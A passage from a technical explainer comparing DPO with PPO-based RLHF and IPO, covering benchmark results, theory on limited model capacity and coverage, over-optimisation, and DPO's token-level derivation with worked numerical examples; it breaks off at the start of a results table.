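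For dialogue, the team used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of 170,000 conversations and tested only exchanges with a single human turn. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. The resulting model matched or beat "best of 128", a method that samples 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one that a separate reward model scores highest. DPO was also the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred responses in the dataset. However, the comparison with PPO relied on a public PPO model trained by others. The team found no prompt or temperature at which this model beat the base Pythia-2.8B, so they used best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

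The Reddit summarisers were also tested on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset without further training. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 0.31 and 0.23. Both policies lost most comparisons, but DPO lost fewer even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts. This suggests that learning without a separate reward model need not generalise worse, though it is only one transfer test, with models of at most 6 billion parameters.

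### Later comparisons

The starting model made a large difference in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which again used the HH-RLHF data, with models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The study compared every trained model with the original instruction-tuned model of its family. When training started from that original model, DPO brought no improvement, winning 46.9% of the decided comparisons on Qwen and 47.1% on Gemma. An objective that used a reward directly won 72.4% on Qwen and 68.4% on Gemma.

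With supervised fine-tuning first, DPO had a win rate of 82.0% on Qwen, compared with 73.8% for the direct-reward objective. On Gemma, DPO had 54.2% and the direct-reward objective 75.9%. Fine-tuning alone reached 79.0% on Qwen, so it accounts for most of DPO's success there. These win rates are against a common opponent, not between the methods, and ties were frequent. DPO's 47.1% on Gemma is based on 293 decided comparisons out of 800.

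*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions, in 100 runs, and found that none beat the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. At 1.5 billion parameters, a relative of GRPO called SGRPO scored 8.9 percentage points above DPO, but the ranking of methods changed with model size, so new variants need wide testing. Yang and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance for CPO, their version with explicit preference constraints, but acknowledge that it needs larger tests and larger models.

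*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained both methods from the same starting models on the same preference data, with at most 60,908 examples. PPO did better on every dataset. Its average advantage was 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, though truthfulness tended to fall by 2.5 points. Better preference data had a larger effect than the choice of method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview, puts the study's gain from better data at 8% and its gain from using PPO instead of DPO at 2.5%.

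*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gaps between PPO and DPO. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The team also tested on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels both helpfulness and safety, and on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. They included iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new responses, labels them and trains on the resulting pairs.

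| Test | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a published model | -2.12 | -2.86 | -2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

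The dialogue and safety tests used 7-billion-parameter models, and the programming tests used a 34-billion-parameter model. On CodeContests, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and the model then wrote many meaningless fragments of code. PPO generated its own programs and received a reward for passing the test cases, so it needed no learned reward model. The result is evidence for training a model on its own new attempts with a reliable score, but it doesn't show that a learned reward model would have done as well.

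Xu and colleagues also found that PPO is easy to run badly. With a batch size of 64 and none of their improvements, it solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half of what the supervised model solved before any reinforcement learning. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference policy raised it to 44.4%. This spread is much wider than the gap between PPO and iterative DPO, so it is hard to know how much weak PPO baselines contributed to the 2023 results. With the last improvement, the two methods also no longer shared a fixed reference policy, so the comparison is between practical recipes rather than two ways of optimising the same objective.

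### When a network cannot express the truth

One reason for a gap is that neither the reward model nor the policy can represent every function. Shi and colleagues work out which method does better when one or both are not flexible enough. They assume unlimited data and measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimal policy | Better method |
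|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal, and both optimal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good and sometimes strictly better |
| No | No, with the same set of expressible rewards | Equal, though online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, with different sets | Either can win |

Changing one reward in the three-summary example shows how these gaps arise. The reference probabilities of A, B and C remain 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with $\beta = 1$, but C's reward is now 6 instead of 2. Suppose the policy is too simple to separate B from C, so it can only scale both their probabilities by a common factor, $e^{\theta}$, relative to A.

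Reinforcement learning with the true rewards treats B and C as a group whose average reward is $(0.3\times1 + 0.2\times6)/0.5 = 3$. The best setting is $\theta = 3$, which gives the group 95% of the probability. DPO fits the average rate at which B and C beat A. B wins 73% of the time and C wins 99.8%, and B appears in 1.5 times as many comparisons as C, so the average is 83.8%. This gives $\theta = 1.64$ and puts 84% of the probability on the group. The RLHF policy's net value is 2.36 and DPO's is 2.26. DPO does worse because a win probability can't go above 1, so the average barely reflects how large C's reward is.

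If the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the reward model must give B and C the same score. It assigns both 1.64, and reinforcement learning can then do no better than 2.26. DPO can separate B from C and reaches the true optimum, 4.41. If both networks have the restriction, both methods reach the same solution, $\theta = 1.64$.

Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy and has them labelled. This changes nothing in the example with a restricted policy, because raising B and C by a common factor leaves their ratio unchanged. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail to close the gap in this way even with a carefully designed sampler. They also cite an experiment in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in which online DPO improved little on the standard version with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. However, when both networks are inadequate,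 online sampling can help by fitting the policy to the responses it currently produces.

It is rarely obvious which case applies to a real project. Model size is a poor guide, because judging a response may take a simpler function than writing one. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its policy had 175 billion, but that difference alone doesn't show that the reward model was weak.

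Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large, treating an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF outperformed online DPO with the weak policy, but did worse with the weak reward model. These tests show that the effects can occur in a neural network, though the team created each weakness deliberately. Using the same theory, they attribute DPO's better results on film reviews in 2023 to a weak reward model. That can't be the full explanation, since DPO also outperformed PPO when PPO had the true reward.

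### Ranking responses that were not in the data

A DPO model's implicit reward can rank responses outside the training set, as a reward model's score does. But a reward model only has to score the finished response, while a DPO policy has to divide that score among its token choices. The value of an early token depends on how the reference policy is likely to continue, so the policy may have to learn a complicated function even when the rule for judging a finished response is simple.

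Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task to measure how much more data DPO needs. Each possible first token has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward directly. An estimator that exploits this sparsity can learn the reward from $n$ comparisons with a squared error of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is of order $d/n$ or worse, because the expected effect of the second token mixes in the other features. If we ignore constants and set $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error. This result applies to one artificial task and an estimator designed for it, and ordinary reward-model training does not search for sparse solutions in this way.

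Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large both as a separate reward model and with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. Every model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly. As the number of pairs shrank, the separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on both tasks. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports results for larger models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, which Shi and colleagues cite as showing the same disadvantage for DPO.

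Sensitivity to wording is a plausible reason why DPO's implicit reward does worse than a separate reward model. The implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for particular tokens, so two summaries with the same meaning can get quite different sums. A reward head reads the network's final representation, so its score need not depend as much on each word choice. In principle, a larger dataset with many phrasings would narrow the gap.

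Accuracy on new responses matters most when developers reuse the score. A separate reward model can filter a training set, choose among several outputs at the time of use, or label pairs for a later round of DPO. Best of 128 and some versions of iterative DPO depend on such a model. A DPO model can do these jobs too, but each score requires log-probabilities from both the policy and the reference policy, and it may rank responses less accurately.

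### Responses that the comparisons leave out

If the policy starts producing an odd kind of summary during reinforcement learning that no labeller saw, that summary appears in the next batch and receives a score and a KL penalty. This also works for prompts without preference labels. DPO computes its loss only on the recorded responses, so it cannot directly detect which other responses have become more probable.

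Xu and colleagues prove that if RLHF fits a reward model exactly and then optimises against it exactly, the resulting policy also minimises the DPO loss. But not every policy that minimises the DPO loss can come from RLHF. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the data contains one comparison, which the first response wins. A policy that gives the same responses probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90% minimises the DPO loss. RLHF can't produce this policy because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives.

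The counterexample depends on that zero, which a real language model never gives. A reward model also has no more information than DPO about a response that nobody compared. It could give the third response a very high score by accident, and exact optimisation would then favour that response as well. In practice, the two methods differ in which of the many possible solutions training finds. In a toy test by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight responses per prompt, DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the explicit KL penalty kept PPO from putting much probability on them.

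The effects were larger with a real model. On SafeRLHF, the team first applied DPO to a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on a different dataset, Alpaca, and only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning on safe SafeRLHF responses before DPO, so that the reference policy's outputs were closer to the responses in the comparison data, raised this to 71.8%. With PPO, 99.5% of responses were safe even when training started from the Alpaca model.

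On-policy data closes much of this gap. When the team generated new responses from the model and used a learned reward model to choose the winners, DPO's safety rate rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Helpfulness did not recover. Its score was -2.96 after four rounds, compared with 4.47 for PPO from the same fine-tuned model. This procedure also required a separate reward model and newly generated text, and avoiding both was part of DPO's appeal.

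### Pairs with a certain winner

Suppose everybody prefers the beach summary that mentions the date to one that says only "beach". Let $h$ be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. The DPO loss on the pair is then $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows and never reaches a minimum. The loss is 0.0067 when $\beta = 1$ and $h = 5$, and the same when $\beta = 0.1$ and $h = 50$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the loss flatten more slowly, but at either value, minimising it pushes the policy towards never giving the losing response. In the earlier example with 100 labels, the 12 dissenting votes stopped the gap at about 2, but this pair has no dissenting votes to limit it.

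Most datasets have just one label per pair, so a close call can look like a certainty. In the 2023 film-review pairs, the preferences were certain because the response with the higher classifier score always won. The network's limited flexibility somewhat limits overfitting, since it must fit many pairs at once, and stopping training early also helps.

A separate reward model trained on the same pair has the same loss, and its score gap would also grow without limit. But developers stop its training at some finite gap before the policy starts to learn. If that gap is 5, the best policy for those scores has $h = 5$ at $\beta = 1$ and $h = 50$ at $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves. DPO learns the preferences and changes the policy at the same time.

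Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a reply to this problem. It replaces the unbounded reward with a win rate, which always lies between 0 and 1. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse its objective, which in the notation used here is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

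where $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in the comparisons. (Their own $\beta$ is the inverse of this one.) The optimum has the familiar form, with the average win rate $w(y)$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}.$$

Training on pairs amounts to minimising the squared error $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. When one response is certain to win, the gap $h$ stops at 0.5 for $\beta = 1$ and at 5 for $\beta = 0.1$. A larger gap would increase the loss, so $\beta$ again limits the policy.

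The tradeoff is that IPO's result depends on which responses people compared. Suppose that A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time, so people usually prefer A to either alternative. If the three appear equally often in the comparisons, the average win rates (counting a response against itself as 0.5) are 0.533 for A, 0.633 for B and 0.333 for C. With a uniform reference policy, IPO then makes B the most probable response because B beats C so often. A becomes the most probable only if C makes up less than a ninth of the samples.

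Chen and colleagues prove that IPO preserves the correct order under any sampling when preferences grow consistently stronger along the ranking. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property. The example does not, because A is preferred to C less strongly than B is. They also show that drawing more comparisons from highly ranked responses can widen the gaps between them and make the policy less varied. If each new policy generates the next comparisons and becomes the reference, aggressive updates can collapse the policy onto a few responses. With cyclic preferences, the policy can oscillate instead. Chen and colleagues find similar behaviour in DPO, so on-policy data can cause these problems even though it repairs coverage.

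### Why the preferred response can become less likely

DPO raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, but both may fall. Part of the explanation is an identity that holds for every policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start of training, when the two policies are the same, and negative as soon as they differ. So the log-probability of a response drawn from the reference policy must fall on average, whatever the preferences are. (The divergence here has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the RLHF penalty.)

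In the standard DPO recipe, both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. The average log-ratio over winners and losers together is then $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. If $\bar h$ is the average difference between winner and loser, the winners' average log-ratio is

$$\frac{\bar h}{2} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

Preferred responses therefore lose log-probability on average whenever the divergence is greater than half the gap.

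The preferred response's probability can fall even at the exact optimum, so a fall is not by itself a sign that training has failed. In the original three-summary example, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, suppose both members of each pair are drawn independently from the reference policy. At the optimal policy the average gap is 0.499 and the divergence is 0.327, so the winners' average log-ratio is -0.078. It is negative because many winners are copies of A or B, which beat another weak summary but still lose probability to C.

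The danger is that the probability may go somewhere worse. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, examine what happens in a single update. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the network's parameters. For a small step on one pair, the winner's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l.$$

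This is negative when the gradients point in similar directions and the loser's gradient is sufficiently larger. Two beach summaries that share most of their words may have such gradients, in which case lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's. In a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the log-probability of the preferred responses rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout.

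To see where the probability goes, Jian and colleagues asked the same model for $11\times12$ and sampled 500 answers. They then trained it with DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the model's most probable answer, which was not a preferred one. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, but the omitted answer also gained, although nothing in the training data favoured it. The experiment covers one arithmetic question and a small model, so it shows only that this can happen. Reinforcement learning on the same question would have sampled the omitted answer often and given it a score.

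### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps improving on the learned objective while its real quality declines. DPO still has the errors that cause this, because its implicit reward comes from the same limited comparisons as a separate reward model. By the theorem of Xu and colleagues, a policy that exploits an exactly fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss. If labellers slightly favour longer summaries, DPO can learn to pad them, as PPO can. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a small decline late in their dialogue training and suggested it might be over-optimisation, but did not test this.

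Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, examined whether DPO's own measure of success, the preference margin, can diverge from other abilities. He trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of $\beta$ and checked whether each preferred correct answers to short test questions. For Llama 2, runs with larger margins tended to score worse on logic (correlation -0.91), and choosing the run with the largest margin would have selected one of the worst for logic. For Mistral, the correlation was weakly positive (0.27).

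The logic score came from only three questions. Margins are also hard to compare across values of $\beta$, because the gap between implicit rewards contains $\beta$ as a factor, and the same margin can correspond to very different movements away from the reference policy. Pollanen also treats a larger $\beta$ as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, whereas in the DPO derivation a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its reference. The results are a good reason not to choose a model by its margin alone, but they don't establish how often DPO over-optimises or whether it does so sooner than PPO.

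With PPO, developers can track the reward model's score, the KL divergence and the quality of new responses during training. A basic DPO run produces metrics only for its recorded preference pairs. To detect over-optimisation, developers must pause at intervals, generate new responses and judge them by a measure other than the implicit reward.

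## Does a response written token by token still count as one step?

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as a single action, even though a language model writes one token at a time. PPO has the same objective but treats each token as a separate step.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived DPO again with each token as a separate action and arrived at the same loss. So if a model writes its response without interruption, DPO training is the same whether the response counts as one step or many. In the second derivation, each token's log-ratio also measures how much better that token was than the alternatives at that point. It is less clear that the log-ratios of trained models measure this well.

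### Why a single step is the simple case

The value $V^*(s)$ is the best attainable future reward from state $s$, minus the KL penalty. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best still attainable once the policy has taken action $a$ in that state.

When the whole response is one action, nothing follows it, so $Q^*(x,y)$ is simply the reward $r(x,y)$. The value of the prompt, $V^*(x)$, is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the formula for the optimal policy becomes

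$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(Q^*(x,y)-V^*(x))/\beta}.$$

The log-ratio of a response therefore reveals its reward directly, up to a constant for the prompt.

Labellers judge only the finished summary of the beach post, so its first word has no reward of its own. The optimal policy still favours some first words because good summaries more often follow from them. A token's probability reflects its immediate reward plus the value of what can come after it, and the log-ratio alone does not separate the two.

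### Working back from the last token

Suppose that only one token remains to be written. This is a one-step problem whose context is the text so far, and its solution has the form above. One token earlier, choosing $a_t$ brings an immediate reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and leads to the state $s_{t+1}$, from which the best attainable result is $V^*(s_{t+1})$. That is again a one-step problem, with the reward replaced by

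$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

The value of the earlier state is then

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}.$$

Together, these two lines make up the soft Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. "Soft" refers to the second line, which gives a smoothed maximum of the action values that approaches the ordinary maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. After the token that ends the response, $V^*$ is zero because no reward remains. Applying the two lines repeatedly from that point leads back to the prompt.

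The optimal policy at each state has the same form as before, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(Q^*-V^*)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q^*$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

A token's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, equals its reward plus the change in value that it causes. This quantity, $Q^*-V^*$, is the optimal advantage.

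The values look like an obstacle, because nobody knows them. But $V^*(s_1)$ enters with a plus sign for the first token and a minus sign for the second, $V^*(s_2)$ does the same for the second and third, and so on. Adding up all $T$ tokens leaves only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \underbrace{V^*(s_T)}_{0} - V^*(s_0).$$

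The left side is the implicit reward of the whole response. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels from the difference between their total rewards, leaving the DPO loss. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which equals $V^*(s_0)$, cancelled in the same way in the one-step derivation.

Rafailov and colleagues define $Q^*$ slightly differently, to include $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$ as well. The policy is the same, but its probabilities are then the exponentials of $Q^*/\beta$, rescaled to sum to 1. A language model turns its logits (the raw scores of the possible next tokens) into probabilities the same way. Any language model is therefore the optimal action-value function for some reward, though that reward may be strange. Their proof that each reward corresponds to exactly one $Q^*$ works back from the ends of all possible texts. It relies on text only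 growing, so that the model can never return to an earlier state.

### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, each either A or B. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each at both positions, and $\beta = 1$. The reward arrives only at the end and is 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for either BA or BB.

If A comes first, the value is $\log\big(0.5\,e^2 + 0.5\,e^0\big) = 1.434$. If B comes first, it is 1, since both endings have a reward of 1. The value at the start is $\log\big(0.5\,e^{1.434} + 0.5\,e^{1}\big) = 1.240$.

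| Text so far | Next token | Immediate reward | Value afterwards | $Q^*$ | Value before | Log-ratio | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A | 0 | 1.434 | 1.434 | 1.240 | 0.194 | 0.607 |
| none | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.240 | -0.240 | 0.393 |
| A | A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.434 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.434 | -1.434 | 0.119 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

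The two log-ratios for AA are 0.194 and 0.566. They add up to 0.760, which is the reward of 2 minus the starting value of 1.240. The log-ratios for AB add up to -1.240, which is the reward of 0 minus the same starting value.

The first A has a positive log-ratio even though it earns no immediate reward. If the reference policy writes the second token, the expected reward is 1 after either A or B. A is better because the optimal policy can then choose AA. After B, both tokens have a log-ratio of zero, even though either one completes a response with a reward of 1, because the choice between them makes no difference.

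The value of the first A depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, the penalty keeps the second choice close to random, and the value after A is only 1.050. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy can choose AA almost every time, and the value after A rises to 1.931. The value after B is 1 in both cases. The credit a token receives therefore depends on how freely the policy can choose later tokens, as well as on the preferences.

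### The conditions for the cancellation

The derivation requires deterministic transitions. Choosing a token only appends it to the text, so $V^*(s_{t+1})$ is a single number that the next term cancels. If the environment responds unpredictably, the equation for $Q^*$ instead contains an average over possible next states, and the terms along one recorded trajectory no longer cancel exactly.

The two responses must also share a starting state. Otherwise the difference between the values of the two prompts stays in the formula.

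For the values to cancel, both responses must run to their end, where the value is zero. If people compared the first tokens A and B in the example by the rewards received so far, which are both zero, the Bradley-Terry probability would be 0.5. But the log-ratios differ by 0.434 because the values after A and B have not cancelled, so the DPO formula would give 0.61. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) makes the related point that the Bradley-Terry model for whole responses does not describe preferences between partial ones. For example, people may prefer one of two finished summaries but prefer the first half of the other.

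It also matters that RLHF normally counts early and late rewards equally. Other reinforcement learning often uses discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. With discounting, each value would enter the sum with two different weights, and a plain sum of log-ratios would leave a remainder.

Averaging over the length of a response causes a similar problem. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) average token rewards so that long answers have no advantage. If the winner has 40 tokens and the loser 20, a fortieth of $V^*(s_0)$ is left over instead of cancelling. They treat such remainders as part of a fixed constant.

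Under the right conditions, the result holds for two accounts of how people judge. In the Bradley-Terry account used here, people compare total rewards, while in the regret preference model they compare how far the choices in each trajectory fell short of the best available, as measured by the advantages. The advantages sum to the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, which is the same for two complete responses to one prompt, so both accounts predict the same choices between them. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) establishes this equivalence in its own token-level derivation.

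### Many token rewards, one set of preferences

In the one-step case, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changed neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. With several steps, there are many more changes that make no difference. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state that is zero once the response has ended, and define a new reward

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

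This change is called potential-based reward shaping. The added terms cancel along a trajectory in the same way as the values did, and the total reward changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt. The token rewards can therefore look very different while the preferences and the optimal policy stay the same. Here are three equivalent ways to divide up the rewards in the example:

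| Division of the reward | A, then A | A, then B | B, then A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Shaped with $\Phi = 1$ after the first token | 1, 1 | 1, -1 | 1, 0 |
| Log-ratios of the optimal policy | 0.194, 0.566 | 0.194, -1.434 | -0.240, 0 |

The totals in the last row are lower than those in the other two by 1.240 for every response.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any token-level reward can be written as a log-ratio between two policies, up to this kind of shaping. This extends the original DPO paper's theorem to multiple steps. Normalisation again picks out one reward from each class, but it now applies at every state.

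Preference labels cannot identify a true reward that people attached to a single token, so a token's implicit reward does not measure one. A low implicit reward might mean that the token is bad in itself, or that it closed off better continuations.

### Credit assignment at the optimum and before it

Credit assignment means working out which steps of an episode caused its result. At the exact optimum, the log-ratios assign credit in the sense that each one is an advantage. But the training loss contains only their sum over a response.

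Suppose the data for the example contains only comparisons between AA and BB. AA's reward is higher by 1, so people choose it 73% of the time, and the loss is lowest when AA's implicit reward is also higher by 1. The optimal policy meets this condition, but so does a policy that assigns all the credit to the first token, writing A first with probability 0.731 and then picking the second token at random.

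This second policy fits the comparisons perfectly, but it raises the probability of AB, the worst response, from 0.25 to 0.366. The optimal policy lowers it to 0.072. The second policy has an average reward of 1, the same as the untrained reference policy, while the optimal policy averages 1.462.

Comparing other pairs of responses corrects the mistake. AA and AB share their first token, so its log-ratio cancels in the loss. Their comparison therefore depends only on the second token, and it sets the probability of A after A to 0.881. Comparing BA with BB shows that the second token doesn't matter after B. Together with the comparisons of AA with BB, these fully determine the optimal policy.

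For real text, the data covers a tiny share of the possible responses, so much depends on how the network generalises. A single update gives every token of the preferred response the same weight, and does likewise for the rejected one, so the word that decided the label gets no extra weight. Differences in credit build up over many pairs. A word that appears about equally often in preferred and rejected responses gets pushes that roughly cancel, while a word that appears mostly in rejected responses becomes less likely.

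An identity explains why token scores can look orderly even when they are wrong. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that for any policy,

$$\sum_{i\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})} = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

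The left side is the score of a partial response. The right side is a soft average of the scores of all its possible completions, lying between their mean and their maximum. The identity holds without any training because the policy's probabilities for the completions sum to 1. It guarantees that the model's scores of partial responses agree with its scores of complete responses, but not that either agrees with people's judgements. In the example, the policy that gives all the credit to the first token also satisfies the identity.

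### Summaries with deliberate errors

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO on the Reddit comparisons. In one post, a job applicant had named a salary range of \$38,000 to \$45,000 and was then offered \$38,000 for an entry-level position. The team took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to \$250,000 and the job to a management position, and computed the implicit reward of every token in both versions.

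The tokens for the false salary and the false position got low rewards, while the other tokens scored about the same in both versions. The second error got a low reward even with the first already in the context. Results were similar when a "busted knee" was inserted into a summary about a runner and an "iPhone" into one about video cameras.

The training labels applied only to whole summaries, so the model had learned something more specific than its labels. But the evidence is qualitative. The team chose a few summaries and inserted blatant factual errors. They did not measure how often the lowest-scoring tokens were the wrong ones, and they call for larger studies.

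Log-ratios can also be concentrated on a few tokens without preference training. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities under two prompts, one that described the user's preferences (such as mornings) and one that left them blank. The probabilities differed mainly on tokens related to the preference. When two policies differ mainly on one topic, their log-ratio is likely to be largest on words about that topic. Large log-ratios on a few words therefore show that a DPO model has changed in a relevant place, but not that it has estimated an advantage correctly.

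### Searching for the most probable response

The token-level derivation also makes a prediction about search. Some systems improve a model's answers by exploring several continuations and using a separately trained value function to decide which partial texts are promising. Suppose such a search looks $K+1$ tokens ahead and maximises their rewards, plus a term for their probability under the reference policy, plus the value of the state it reaches. Substituting the equation for a single token's log-ratio gives

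$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]+V^*(s_{K+1}) = V^*(s_0)+\beta\sum_{t=0}^{K}\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t).$$

$V^*(s_0)$ is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so maximising the left side means finding the text with the highest probability under the optimal policy. If DPO has found that policy, a simple search for probable text can replace a search guided by a value function.

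Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts (the beams) and extends them all at each step. They generated summaries for 256 held-out Reddit prompts using DPO models with three values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared these with the preferred summaries from the dataset. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rates by 10 to 15%, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as comparable to published gains from value-guided search.

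With more than five beams, the win rates fell and the summaries became much longer. For one post, the 20-beam output finished a summary and then began copying the original post. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, so its bias is unlikely to explain the decline. The team interprets the decline as over-optimisation, in which a more thorough search finds more texts whose implicit reward is too high.

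The improvement at five beams is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that DPO learned correct token values. The reported results include no beam search on a model without preference training, which might also benefit from a search for more probable text. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO showed a similar pattern, improving with two beams and getting worse with more. The equation applies to the optimal policy however a developer obtains it, so the PPO result also agrees with the theory, and the pattern is weak evidence about DPO in particular.

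### Token rewards in later tests

Chen and colleagues examined a grade-school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset, where the errors are less obvious than in the altered summaries. DPO's token rewards were high for line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer, but largely failed to pick out the amounts of money that determined which was correct. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another pair of responses in which the rewards were nearly uniform and distinguished some wrong tokens but not subtler differences.

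These are single examples too, and both works propose competing methods. But Chen and colleagues tested whether the token rewards were useful for training. They trained 70-billion-parameter scorers on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used the scores to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. One scorer gave each response a single score, another supplied DPO's token rewards, and the third was their own token-level model, Q-RM. Q-RM is also trained on labels for whole responses, but its network only scores tokens and doesn't have to generate them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

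| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
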